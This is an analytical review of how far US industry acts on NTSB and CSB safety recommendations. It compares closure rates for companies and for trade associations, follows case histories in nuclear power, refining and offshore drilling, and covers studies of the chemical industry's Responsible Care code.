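In 2025, the latest year with figures, the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, so 88 per cent of these closures were acceptable. Dividing the 67 by the 131 recommendations the board issued that year would not give a meaningful rate, because most closures concern recommendations from earlier years, and the board counts a closure once for each recipient but a new recommendation only once.

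Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, avoided this problem by following a fixed group, the 187 aviation recommendations that the board issued from 2015 to 2019. By the end of January 2025, at least five years after issuing them, the board had closed 118: 80 as acceptable or better, 29 as unacceptable, four as reconsidered and five because their addressees no longer existed. The other 69 were still open, 14 of them with an unacceptable response.

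The CSB's *Office of Recommendations Stats* (2022) has the latest full breakdown of the agency's recommendations. It gives a total of 841, but its status counts add up to 861. The Board had closed 774 recommendations, 641 of them as acceptable or better and 46 as unacceptable. The CSB's *Fiscal Year 2020 Closed Recommendations Follow-Up Report* (2022) separately counts 156 closures over five years, 45 of them without implementation.

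| Recommendations | Closed as acceptable or better | Closed in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSB, all years to April 2022 | 641 | 774 | 83% |
| CSB, closed October 2014 to September 2019 | 111 | 156 | 71% |
| CSB, closed October 2020 to September 2021 | 28 | 41 | 68% |
| NTSB aviation, issued 2015 to 2019 | 80 | 118 | 68% |

The rates for recent periods are well below the CSB's rate for its whole history. The apparent exception is the NTSB's 88 per cent for 2025, which leaves out recommendations that the board reconsidered or that events overtook. With the same exclusions, the aviation group's rate would be 73 per cent, which is still a good deal lower. The group also consists mostly of recommendations to the FAA, which can take many years to change a rule.

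Outsiders often quote the number of open recommendations instead. Coyle's blog post *CSB Updated the Status of 6 Investigation Recommendations* (2026) gave it as 116 of 1,035 in May 2026. That figure is plausible, since a later counter on the CSB website showed 129 of 1,061, or about one in eight.

A low open count isn't good evidence of uptake, because a board can also close a recommendation when it gives up on the recipient. According to CSB's *Recommendations Statistics*, 24 per cent of recommendations were open in early 2017, and the Board had closed 23 as unacceptable. By April 2022 only 10 per cent were open, but the number closed as unacceptable had doubled to 46.

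### Companies against associations and standards bodies

The CSB has published a breakdown of its 156 closed recommendations by type of recipient. Companies or their plants received 56, trade associations 23, professional organisations nine and standards developers three. Most of the rest went to governments. The breakdown doesn't give outcomes by type of recipient.

The same report does allow a rough comparison by purpose, because it explains how its staff narrowed the list of recommendations for a follow-up survey. After removing the 45 that nobody had implemented, they removed 28 that had produced an industry guide or a voluntary standard. The original list had 34 with that purpose, so recipients had implemented 82 per cent of them. Recipients had implemented all four recommendations to communicate something, but only 18 of the 31 that proposed new regulations.

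The remaining 87 covered repairs at particular sites, company policies, research, enforcement and a few other matters, and recipients had implemented 61 of them, or 70 per cent. Only 59 of the 87 were for a particular site or company to fix. The staff did not give separate outcomes for those 59, so their rate could be anywhere from 56 to 100 per cent. Companies may therefore have done much worse or clearly better than collective bodies, given the 82 per cent rate for guides and standards.

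A small count taken directly from the CSB's alphabetical list covers eight investigations and studies from two stretches of the list. The first five are CITGO, combustible dust, ConAgra, remote isolation of equipment and CTA Acoustics. The other three, from further down, are Little General, Loy Lange and LyondellBasell's plant at La Porte. The count includes 20 of the 22 recommendations from CTA Acoustics and all those from the other seven. It leaves out government recipients, and it counts a recommendation to several organisations once for each organisation. Professional bodies and an industry training council are grouped with trade associations and standards bodies.

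| Recipient | Closed as acceptable or better | Closed as unacceptable | Still open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Associations, standards bodies and similar organisations | 14 | 0 | 3 | 17 |

All the recommendations to companies in this sample succeeded. In the other group all but three did, and those three date from 2023 and 2024 and may yet succeed. Two of them, to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the Valve Manufacturers Association, came from the investigation of a fatal chemical release at La Porte, where workers had removed the wrong parts from a valve. Both organizations still had work to do. LyondellBasell and its contractor changed their policies on such work, and the Board closed all three of its recommendations to them. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, satisfied the Board with an alternative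 to the change the Board had recommended in a valve standard.

Companies and collective bodies had to do very different things. Of the 24 recommendations to companies, 21 concerned the company's own plant, policies, records or training. The 17 recommendations to collective bodies were for revised standards, training material, technical help and messages to members. None of the 17 required the body to show that any member had changed its practice.

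Besides the cases that followed the Texas City and Husky refinery explosions, API was involved in a less successful one. After an accident at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, the CSB recommended that API add binding minimum requirements to two of its documents to prevent hot hydrogen from damaging steel. API was to prohibit the use of carbon steel above a certain temperature and hydrogen pressure. The CSB closed both recommendations and classed the outcome as unacceptable.

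A related recommendation asked a refiner, evidently Tesoro, to put the new requirements into effect once API had written them. API had not written any, so the Board closed that recommendation as no longer applicable. API is therefore counted as having two failures and the company none, although the change did not reach the company's refineries by that route. A recommendation to a collective body involves an extra step, because companies must then adopt what the body produces. Here the process failed before any company had to decide whether to do so.

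### What "closed" meant for Givaudan and AL Solutions

On 12 November 2024 a pressure vessel exploded at a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, where Givaudan made caramel colouring, killing two workers and seriously injuring three others. The CSB found several problems, including poor management of the dangers of sugar ingredients that decompose when overheated.

In May 2026 the CSB recommended that the Corn Refiners Association alert members that make corn syrup to the accident and its causes. The association was also to ask them to add the decomposition temperature, the products of decomposition and the consequences of overheating to their safety data sheets, which describe a substance's hazards to users. The association did both, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2026). On 6 August, both Board members who voted approved closing the recommendation, which had been open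 for only 71 days (Messer, *Board Action Report*, 2026).

The association had done what the CSB wanted, so "Closed – Acceptable Action" was correct under the Board's rules. But the published summary doesn't give the number of members that make corn syrup or the number that changed their data sheets. Of the five steps of uptake, it shows only a reply and a collective output. Anywhere from none to all of the members could have adopted the change.

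The CSB also recommended that a single supplier, International Molasses Corporation, add the same three pieces of information to its own data sheets for invert sugar, another sugar syrup. It closed that recommendation as acceptable too. Here the verdict means that the sheets have changed. The company's customers may still ignore the sheets, but the verdict covers one more step than the same verdict for the association.

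The Givaudan closure isn't unusual. After a dust explosion at CTA Acoustics in Kentucky, the CSB recommended that the American Chemistry Council tell its members about the findings and emphasise that dust from phenolic resins can explode. The CSB closed that recommendation as acceptable too. It also asked Borden Chemical, a resin supplier, to put a warning about explosive dust on its own data sheets, and was satisfied with Borden's response.

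By contrast, the CSB sent four recommendations to a single company, AL Solutions, after a fatal dust explosion. In October 2020 it closed all four as "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received". Writing to one named company, with nobody else to blame, was evidently not enough to get an acceptable response. The label doesn't distinguish refusal from silence, and a company that never replies might still have improved its plant without telling anyone. Even so, this verdict gives outsiders more reason to doubt conditions at AL Solutions than the Givaudan verdict gives them to trust corn refiners' data sheets.

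The four recommendations also show how easily one recipient can shift the figures. They were four of the ten that the CSB closed as unacceptable in the fiscal year that began in October 2020. If they and API's two failures after the Tesoro accident were added to the small count above, companies would drop from a perfect record to 24 acceptable closures out of 28, slightly worse than the collective bodies' 14 out of 16.

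A board can at least embarrass a company to which it has addressed a recommendation. In 2025 the CSB publicly criticised Didion Milling, the owner of a Wisconsin mill that had exploded in 2017, for taking no action on nine recommendations. The following month the CSB upgraded all nine to an acceptable response because Didion had reported that it had implemented them or intended to. Coyle (2025), in *CSB Updated the Status of 15 Incident Recommendations*, thought the criticism had worked. The timing supports this, and by 2026 the CSB had closed at least two of the nine as acceptable. The CSB would find it hard to put the same pressure on a corn refiner that ignored its association's message, because the CSB's file contains no recommendation to that refiner.

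### Checks after closure

A company can also make a change that satisfies a board and later reverse it. To find out how often this happens, the CSB surveyed recipients whose recommendations it had closed between October 2014 and September 2019. Regulations limited it to nine questionnaires, seven of which covered two or more recommendations each. Eight recipients replied, and Chevron declined. Of the 18 recommendations covered by the replies, 15 (83 per cent) were still in effect. One of the other three had lapsed because the plant had closed.

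All nine recipients were single organisations: eight companies and a university. The CSB left out industry guides and standards because it thought their publishers were unlikely to rescind them, and its staff confirmed that all 28 documents or changes were still in effect. It also left out four recommendations to communicate something, because these were one-time actions. Both decisions make sense for checking on the addressee, but nobody asked the member firms whether they were following the guides or had acted on the messages.

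The survey's evidence on companies is fairly weak because the companies reported on themselves. It is still more evidence than exists for the members of associations, and the CSB is unlikely to add to it soon. The CSB's *Recommendation Statuses* lists only three such surveys, and the Board voted in June 2024 to drop the five-yearly report, according to Lyon's *Board Action Report* (2024).

### Different tasks for different addressees

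Because investigators give different addressees different tasks, even a complete table of closure rates by recipient could mislead. Suppose that companies complete 98 per cent of easy tasks, such as sending a message, and 75 per cent of hard ones, such as rebuilding equipment, while associations complete 95 per cent and 60 per cent. If 90 per cent of the associations' tasks are easy but only 20 per cent of the companies' are, associations will complete about 92 per cent of their tasks and companies about 80 per cent, even though companies do better at both kinds.

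These percentages are invented, but the real records have the same problem. In Roggow's group of aviation recommendations, 131 went to the FAA, 19 to manufacturers, 15 to associations and only three to operators such as airlines. Manufacturers mostly received recommendations about how people interact with equipment, and next most often about procedures. Associations were often asked to encourage members to review their policies or guidance. Several recommendations that went to more than one organisation concerned flight training.

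A recommendation's subject seems to affect whether it is carried out. Among closed recommendations about the interface between people and equipment, 21 were acceptable and four unacceptable, a success rate of 84 per cent. Among those about training, 16 were acceptable and ten unacceptable, a rate of 62 per cent. Roggow did not test these differences statistically, and one recommendation could have several subjects. If the differences are real, manufacturers had the easier tasks in aviation. In the CSB's files, the associations that only had to send a message probably had the easier tasks. A raw comparison could therefore be biased in opposite directions in the two industries.

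Roggow did not publish closure rates by addressee, and the rate for associations would have rested on only 15 recommendations. He analysed the tone of the letters with software that rates words as positive or negative, then corrected the results by hand. Correspondence with associations was more positive than with most other addressees. This is weak evidence of uptake, because about 60 per cent of the sentiment was positive both in files that the board had closed as acceptable and in open files with an unacceptable response. Roggow judged most associations to be allies in spreading the board's recommendations, but some never replied.

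The wording of a recommendation can also depend on the recipient. The CSB expects to discuss a draft with its recipient, so an association could argue for a task it knows it can complete. A company could do the same, but an association has the stronger argument because it can't order its members to change their equipment. A high closure rate may therefore partly reflect how modest the recommendations were.

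A fairer comparison would use recommendations that went to several addressees in the same words. Roggow describes two. The NTSB recommended that the FAA and three companies that run control towers under contract use recent mid-air collisions in controllers' training and brief their staff on the controllers' errors in those accidents. The three contractors, which are smaller private organisations, satisfied the board on both points, while the response of the FAA, a large public agency, was unacceptable.

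That result is about contractors and a government agency, so it doesn't show how an association would have done. Ten of the 187 recommendations had more than one addressee, but most of these went to several associations rather than to an association and a company. The NTSB's public database goes back to 1967 and covers every mode of transport, so it may contain enough matched recommendations to compare closures properly. Researchers would still have to visit the associations' members to compare practice.

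## Case histories: nuclear power, refining and offshore drilling

The boards' files mostly cover the association but not its members, so finding out what the members did requires following particular recommendations through an industry for years. Three American industries have enough records to try this: nuclear power after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, oil refining after explosions in 2005 and 2018, and offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010.

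### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but no clear warning had reached the operators at Three Mile Island. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny.

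The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* makes recommendations to the nuclear industry as a whole. The commission wanted strict government standards but doubted that meeting them would guarantee safety, so it also recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence". It asked the industry to establish a programme of standards and independent evaluations. It also asked the industry to collect reports of operating experience from every plant and share them quickly, with deadlines for any changes the reports showed were needed.

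The Kemeny Commission (1979) suggested that the "recently created" Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) might run this programme. So the electricity companies had begun to organise before the commission reported on 30 October, and might have built much the same institute without its advice.

INPO inspects each nuclear station with teams that include staff on loan from other companies. Between visits, it monitors plants using data on equipment, power output and unplanned events. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place explains that INPO writes up an "area for improvement" when its reviews or monitoring reveal a large enough gap. A plant's managers can compare its results with those of the rest of the industry. Each evaluation also produces a rating from 1, the best, to 5, which INPO shares with the heads of the other companies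 but not with the public.

Those chief executives met several times a year and had to attend the meeting on plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

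Joseph Rees (1994) called his book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at any plant could hurt every company. INPO gave the chief executives the information they needed to pressure a company with a badly run plant, and held meetings where they could do so.

Rees also described a case where this pressure was not enough. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors, and the top executives left. On Rees's account, INPO's influence depends partly on companies knowing that the NRC can step in.

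Insurance gives reactor operators another reason to cooperate with INPO. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Devanney, a blogger who admires INPO, writes that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He is a weak source for that claim, but the industry's own insurer does take INPO's evaluations into account.

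This case can be followed through all five steps of uptake. The industry replied by setting up INPO, INPO produced standards, every company with an operating reactor joined, and inspectors observed what the staff did. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the next two decades. But the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years and the companies gained experience, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

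INPO's secrecy makes this even harder. Two members of Congress asked the government's auditors to review how the NRC worked with INPO, partly because INPO's evaluations could be useful to the regulator (GAO 1991). In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC didn't have to release reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Companies are probably more open with an inspector who keeps their secrets, but people who live near a plant can't find out its rating.

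Critics also have reason to question INPO's independence and how much its inspectors notice. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of 12 chief executives and two presidents from the member companies, so the companies that INPO inspects also govern it. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years, and inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

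INPO can no longer assume that nuclear companies will join. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to do so. One developer of a new type of reactor, TerraPower, has joined, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*.

### Texas City and the trailers

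On 23 March 2005 a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overflowed while workers were starting up the unit. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All of the dead had been in or around trailers that BP had provided for contractors near the unit. One trailer was only 121 feet away.

The CSB made 26 recommendations to nine recipients and had successfully closed 25 by March 2025, according to its *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. Only seven of the 26 went to industry bodies, so this is limited evidence that advice to a whole industry succeeds. BP received 12 and a contractor one, and the CSB closed all 13. Trade unions received three, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, received the other three.

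The only recommendation still open is that OSHA require companies to review the safety consequences of mergers, staff cuts and budget cuts. Of the nine recipients, only OSHA could have compelled every refinery to change, and the CSB rates OSHA's response as unacceptable.

Two of the seven recommendations to industry bodies were to send their members safety alerts about trailers. In a third, the CSB asked API for new guidance on where to place trailers. API responded by issuing Recommended Practice 753, which bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas and limits how many people may work in portable buildings nearby. The CSB closed that recommendation on 14 March 2008, less than three years after the explosion.

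The CSB offers one example of the next two steps, adoption and practice. The Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, moved contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s, and from 2013 it required blast-resistant trailers during major maintenance. The first change may have come before the Texas City explosion, in which case neither the explosion nor API's guidance caused it. The second fits the guidance better, but came about five years after the CSB had closed the file. A refinery's trailers are visible from the air, so counting them at a hundred refineries before and after 2007 would have taken fairly little work.

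### Recommended Practice 754

Before the explosion, refiners had mostly measured safety by counting injuries such as those from slips and falls, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. In March 2007 the CSB recommended that API and the United Steelworkers union write a standard for better indicators. It would include "lagging" indicators, which count past releases and fires, and "leading" indicators, such as overdue inspections, which might warn of future ones.

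The union withdrew from the drafting committee in August 2009 because it thought that management had too many of the votes. API went on without it and published Recommended Practice 754 in April 2010. Keim (2012), in *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion*, explained its four tiers:

| Tier | What a company counts | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with more serious consequences, such as injuries, damage or a large spill | The public |
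| 2 | Similar releases with lesser consequences | The public |
| 3 | Near misses, such as a pressure above the safe limit | Mainly the plant |
| 4 | Management of safety, such as training and maintenance completed on time | Mainly the plant |

To compare plants of different sizes, companies divide the number of events by the total hours worked and multiply by 200,000, roughly the hours 100 people work in a year.

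The CSB evaluated the new practice in 2012, and its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* lists nine serious shortcomings. One was that Tier 1 and 2 events were too rare to measure the safety of a single site. Later figures support this. In 2025, 92 refineries reported 77 Tier 1 events, an average of 0.84 each. If such events occur at random, a refinery with average risk has a 43 per cent chance of a year without one, and a refinery twice as dangerous still has a 19 per cent chance, so neighbours can infer very little about a refinery's safety from one such year.

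Near misses and overdue maintenance are more common and would be more informative, but companies define those measures themselves and don't have to publish them. CSB's *Board Concludes American Petroleum Institute Has Made "Acceptable" Progress on Recommendation* (2012) added that neither regulators nor the public would be able to judge individual sites or many of the companies. The CSB nevertheless rated API's response acceptable and kept the recommendation open, because API was due to revise the text.

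Unusually for a trade association's guidance, there are figures on how many companies use it. API collects their reports each year:

| Year | Companies | Refineries | Share of US refining capacity | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 19 | 75 | 80% | 165 | 0.123 |
| 2015 | 31 | 95 | 90% | 147 | 0.095 |
| 2020 | 29 | 101 | 93% | 85 | 0.061 |
| 2025 | 26 | 92 | 94% | 77 | 0.057 |

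Companies with nearly all of the country's refining capacity have therefore adopted at least the reporting part of a voluntary practice and kept it up for years. This is much better evidence of uptake than a published document, but it covers only half of the practice. API states in slides about the annual survey that it does not collect Tier 3 and 4 measures, so the survey can't show whether plants act on their own warning signs.

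The early figures also suggest that the first companies to report were the safer ones. The American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), another trade association with a parallel survey, counted 225 Tier 1 events at 105 refineries for 2011. If those include all 75 refineries in API's table, the other 30 had 60 events in about 22 million hours of work, more than four times the rate of API's group. The totals may differ for other reasons, and in 2012 Keim gave API's coverage for 2011 as 91 per cent of capacity, well above the later figure. But API's Tier 1 rate also rose in 2015, when the number of companies increased from 24 to 31.

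Published claims about the last step, effect, vary with the starting year. API reports that the five-year average of the Tier 1 rate has fallen by 33 per cent since 2012. But the 2012 "average" covers only two years, one of which, 2011, was unusually bad. Measured from the first full five-year average, for 2011 to 2015, the fall is 26 per cent. An API-sponsored article in Hart Energy puts the decline from 2011 to 2020 at more than 50 per cent, which is right only if the starting point is 2011 alone. The five-year average was lowest in 2020 and has risen slightly since.

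The drop of about a quarter may be real, which would mean fewer fires and leaks. If the more dangerous refineries joined late, they would have made the trend look worse than it was. But nobody has comparable figures from before the practice existed, and companies classify their own events. The CSB had also recommended that OSHA inspect refineries across the country, and OSHA did so to the CSB's satisfaction, so companies may have been responding to inspectors as much as to API.

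Keim told the CSB in 2012 that API expected to publish results for named companies once it had the data for 2014. That would have let investors, insurers and neighbours compare refiners. API's published series still gave only industry totals for 2025.

The CSB closed the recommendation in October 2022, more than fifteen years after making it. The CSB recorded that its staff bought the third edition and checked it against API's letter. The drafting committee still had no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups, so the Board classed the outcome as an acceptable alternative. The Board assessed the text of the standard, not how refineries used it. API (2026) announced a fourth edition in August that keeps Tiers 3 and 4 for internal use, so one of the CSB's main objections from 2012 still applies.

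Recommendations to BP itself had limits too. In 2022 naphtha overflowed from a vessel at another BP refinery, near Toledo, Ohio, and caused a fatal fire. Hydrocarbon Processing's *US Chemical Safety Board issues final report into fatal 2022 fire* (2024) reported that the CSB found similarities with the overflow at Texas City. By then the CSB had closed all 12 of its recommendations to BP, and API had revised its guide to pressure-relief systems to cover overfilling. Eight of the 12 applied only to the Texas City refinery, so carrying them out did not directly make Toledo safer. The other four went to BP's global board and might have been expected to improve safety at Toledo.

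### Husky and the other association

The Husky refinery that had moved its trailers exploded on 26 April 2018. Workers were shutting down its fluid catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels, when air mixed with hydrocarbons inside the equipment. The explosion and fire injured 36 workers and caused $550 million in damage to the site. In December 2022 the CSB recommended that API publish a guide to operating such units safely.

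API's guidance can take more than a decade to appear after an accident. A tank overflowed and exploded at Caribbean Petroleum in Puerto Rico in 2009, and API published a revised standard on overfilling in September 2020, according to CSB. API's new advice on responding to leaks came out in October 2024, twelve years after the fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery that prompted the recommendation for it.

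This time AFPM did the work, although the CSB hadn't asked it to. After the accident, an AFPM committee had started developing regional workshops on cracking units, and it adapted them to cover everything in the recommendation to API. The CSB later counted 18 workshops with more than 700 participants, covering 76 of the 93 refineries in the United States and Canada with such units. AFPM also put checklists and safety bulletins online, free to anyone.

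CSB staff attended one workshop, in Richmond, California, in March 2025. Two months later, according to CSB, the Board voted to close its recommendation to API, classing API's response as an acceptable alternative. The Board had also recommended that Honeywell UOP, a technology company, join the API committee that would write the guide. It closed that recommendation in July because, according to CSB, the company had helped with the workshops instead.

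One of the two associations volunteered for the job, though one would expect diffusion of responsibility to make each leave it to the other. One volunteer was enough because the task was to produce teaching material that every refinery could use. The workshops also reached people who work at the plants, which a printed guide might not have done.

Attendance at the workshops does not show that refineries changed their practices. There were about nine participants for each refinery covered, and a refinery runs day and night with several shifts. Participants were supposed to go home with a list of improvements for their own site, but CSB does not say how many of these were made. It nevertheless concludes that safety in these units has "undoubtedly been improved". There is also no such information for the 17 refineries that the workshops had not reached, which may well include those least interested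 in safety.

Knowing about another company's accident was not enough to keep Husky's workers safe. Husky knew that a cracking unit had exploded in 2015 at a refinery in Torrance, California. But CSB (2023) found that Husky's workers didn't realise material could also flow in the opposite direction from the flow at Torrance.

The CSB also made recommendations to Cenovus Energy, which had merged with Husky, and Cenovus's response to one of them is easier to assess. Cenovus carried it out at Superior, and at other refineries it hired an expert to check the operating and training manuals. According to Coyle (2024), in *CSB Updates Status of Seven Accident Investigation Recommendation*, Cenovus sent the final report to the CSB, which was satisfied. This shows that someone checked the manuals at particular refineries, but not that operators follow them. Nobody has shown that such a check took place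 at the refineries that sent people to the workshops.

### Offshore drilling and the Center for Offshore Safety

On 20 April 2010 the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 workers and led to a huge oil spill. CSB noted that company executives had flown to the rig partly to congratulate the crew on its low injury rate. BP's Texas City refinery had held a lunch for the same reason on the day it exploded. Two days after the Macondo blowout, API published its indicators for refineries, which didn't apply to drilling.

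A commission appointed by President Barack Obama published *Deep Water* in January 2011. The commission admired INPO and recommended that the oil industry create its own safety institute. It did not want API to run the institute, because API lobbied for the industry and had a record of opposing stricter safety regulation. It would be awkward for API to argue against new rules while announcing that its members were unsafe.

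The industry carried out half of this advice. In 2011 it created the Center for Offshore Safety, but put it inside API. The Center shares lessons between companies and sets requirements for the auditors who check members' safety management systems. It does not send its own teams to every rig or rate companies in front of their peers.

In 1993, when the government was considering a rule of its own, API published Recommended Practice 75 on safety management systems. For 17 years, companies could choose whether to follow it. In October 2010, before the commission had reported, the federal regulator made the practice compulsory for companies operating in federal waters. A later rule brought in outside auditors. An operator could still have complete documentation that its crews ignored, which is a problem for auditors of any management system.

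In *Strengthening the Safety Culture of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* (2016), the National Academies found that the Center, created in response to the commission's recommendation, lacked the independence the commission had wanted because it still belonged to API. They also found that much of the industry had not joined.

Progress on the CSB's recommendations to API after the Macondo blowout has been slow. In June 2014 the CSB recommended that API issue guidance on managing the equipment and procedures that prevent a major accident. That recommendation was still awaiting a response or an evaluation in December 2016, according to an archived copy of the CSB's *Macondo Blowout and Explosion*, and it remained open after a vote in July 2022. The CSB found that API's work still lacked, among other things, a requirement for independent verification. On another recommendation, the CSB found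 that the fourth edition of API's practice on management systems was satisfactory on three points and fell short on five, including corporate governance and safety indicators.

The Center has also taken on work that the CSB meant for the government. The CSB addressed two of its recommendations to the federal offshore regulator, and reported that it closed them as acceptable alternatives after the Center carried them out in part. The advice may have reached the same companies, but only the Center's members have agreed to follow its programme.

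### Comparing the cases

| | Nuclear: INPO | Refining: Practice 754 | Refining: cracking workshops | Offshore: the Center and Practice 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Teams visit every station | Voluntary site assessments | None | Auditors check management systems |
| Sanctions | Pressure from other chief executives, insurance | No published results for named companies | None | Government penalties for breaking the rule |
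| Independence | Separate from the industry's lobby, but member companies govern it | Part of a lobbying association | Part of a lobbying association | Part of a lobbying association |
| Regulator's backing | Strong: the NRC can close a plant | Weak: reporting to API is voluntary | None | Strong since 2010 for management systems |
| Furthest step with good evidence | Practice | Adoption, and practice for reporting | Collective output and attendance | Adoption, because the law requires it |

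Refiners have something like INPO's inspections. Hart Energy reports that API has completed more than 155 site assessments worldwide and shares the results without naming anyone. A refinery that would do badly can choose not to apply, whereas a nuclear plant must be inspected as long as its owner belongs to INPO.

An industry body's advice thus seems to be followed more where someone inspects each firm and a regulator backs the inspectors. Part of this pattern comes from how people gather evidence. INPO records what staff do during its visits, but nobody visits refineries to see what came of a workshop, so they may have changed a great deal without any record of it.

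Nuclear power also has inspection, sanctions and a strong regulator, while the refining cases have little of any of them. Comparing the two therefore can't show which feature matters most, or whether they work only in combination. The industries also differ economically. Around 1980, most American electricity companies had regional monopolies and could ask the state to let them recover their costs from customers. The Kemeny Commission recommended that state agencies consider safety when setting electricity prices. Oil refiners compete with one another, so a refiner that spends more on safety than its rivals may lose money.

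The selection of cases is another weakness. People write books about INPO because they think it succeeded, and investigators praise the workshops that went well. An industry body that accepted a recommendation in 1985, never acted on it and later dissolved would probably not appear in a list of case histories.

Changes within one industry are somewhat better evidence, because much else stays the same. At Peach Bottom, INPO's criticism had little effect until the NRC shut the plant, and a large effect afterwards. In offshore drilling, a recommended practice that had been voluntary became compulsory in 2010. Both cases suggest that a regulator's backing matters. But in each case a scandal or disaster coincided with the regulator's action, and could have changed managers' minds without it.

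The reluctant nuclear start-ups may provide a better test. If some join INPO and others stay out while the NRC regulates them all, researchers could use the NRC's public inspection findings to check whether members run their plants more safely than non-members. The more careful companies would probably be the ones that join, so researchers would have to compare each company's record before and after joining. They will also have to wait until enough of the new reactors are running.

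## Studies of industry codes, certified standards and auditors

American chemical plants must report their toxic emissions to the government every year, so researchers can compare members of an industry body with other firms. Their studies cover thousands of plants, including those of companies that no one would choose for a case study.

### How Responsible Care worked

The American Chemistry Council (ACC), then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched its Responsible Care code in the late 1980s. A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and industry polls showed that most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash, who has catalogued the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that such codes have appeared only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy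 or lacking self-control.

Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as process safety and pollution prevention, but it set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could decide by how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

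Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

### Emissions at members' plants

To compare plants of different kinds, King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate. They averaged the scores of each company's plants and checked whether members' scores improved faster than those of non-members from 1990 to 1996.

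Members improved slightly more slowly than non-members, by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself at other times, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This test relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the code had slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up.

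Weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in these years. After the code began, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points at non-members and by about 2 at members. If the association had looked only at its own members, it would have seen emissions falling and could easily have credited the code. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped indirectly, by turning the attention of campaigners and others to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the code's effect.

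Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought King and Lenox's study did not settle the question. Companies choose whether to join the code, and if those that find it hardest to cut pollution are the most likely to join, simply comparing members with non-members makes the code look worse than it is. King and Lenox had also estimated plant size partly from a production figure that companies reported inconsistently, so that a fall in output of a fifth might be entered as 0.8, 8 or 80.

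They solved this by using the circumstances of the company's other plants, which can make the company more likely to join but don't directly change emissions at the plant being studied. If Dow Chemical is under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining becomes more attractive to the whole company, but the pressure gives it no direct reason to cut emissions at a plant in Louisiana. Lower emissions in Louisiana would then be evidence that the code works.

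They found instead that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution, by 15.9 per cent in their final estimate, which covers 1988 to 2001. The average plant in their sample was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offsets more than three years of cuts. The method assumes that a company's plants don't learn from one another, which seems doubtful. But if they do, the method would make the code look better than it was, so this weakness can't explain the increase.

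The size of the increase is much less certain than the absence of a reduction. An earlier version of the study found that pollution per worker increased by 7 to 9 per cent, but only in some of its calculations. The conclusion that members did worse depends entirely on the statistical adjustment. In the unadjusted figures, members' average pollution intensity fell by 11.8 per cent a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6 per cent at other plants.

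### Serious accidents under the same code

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But members' plants may have been more dangerous to begin with, so the researchers again looked for something that affects only the decision to join.

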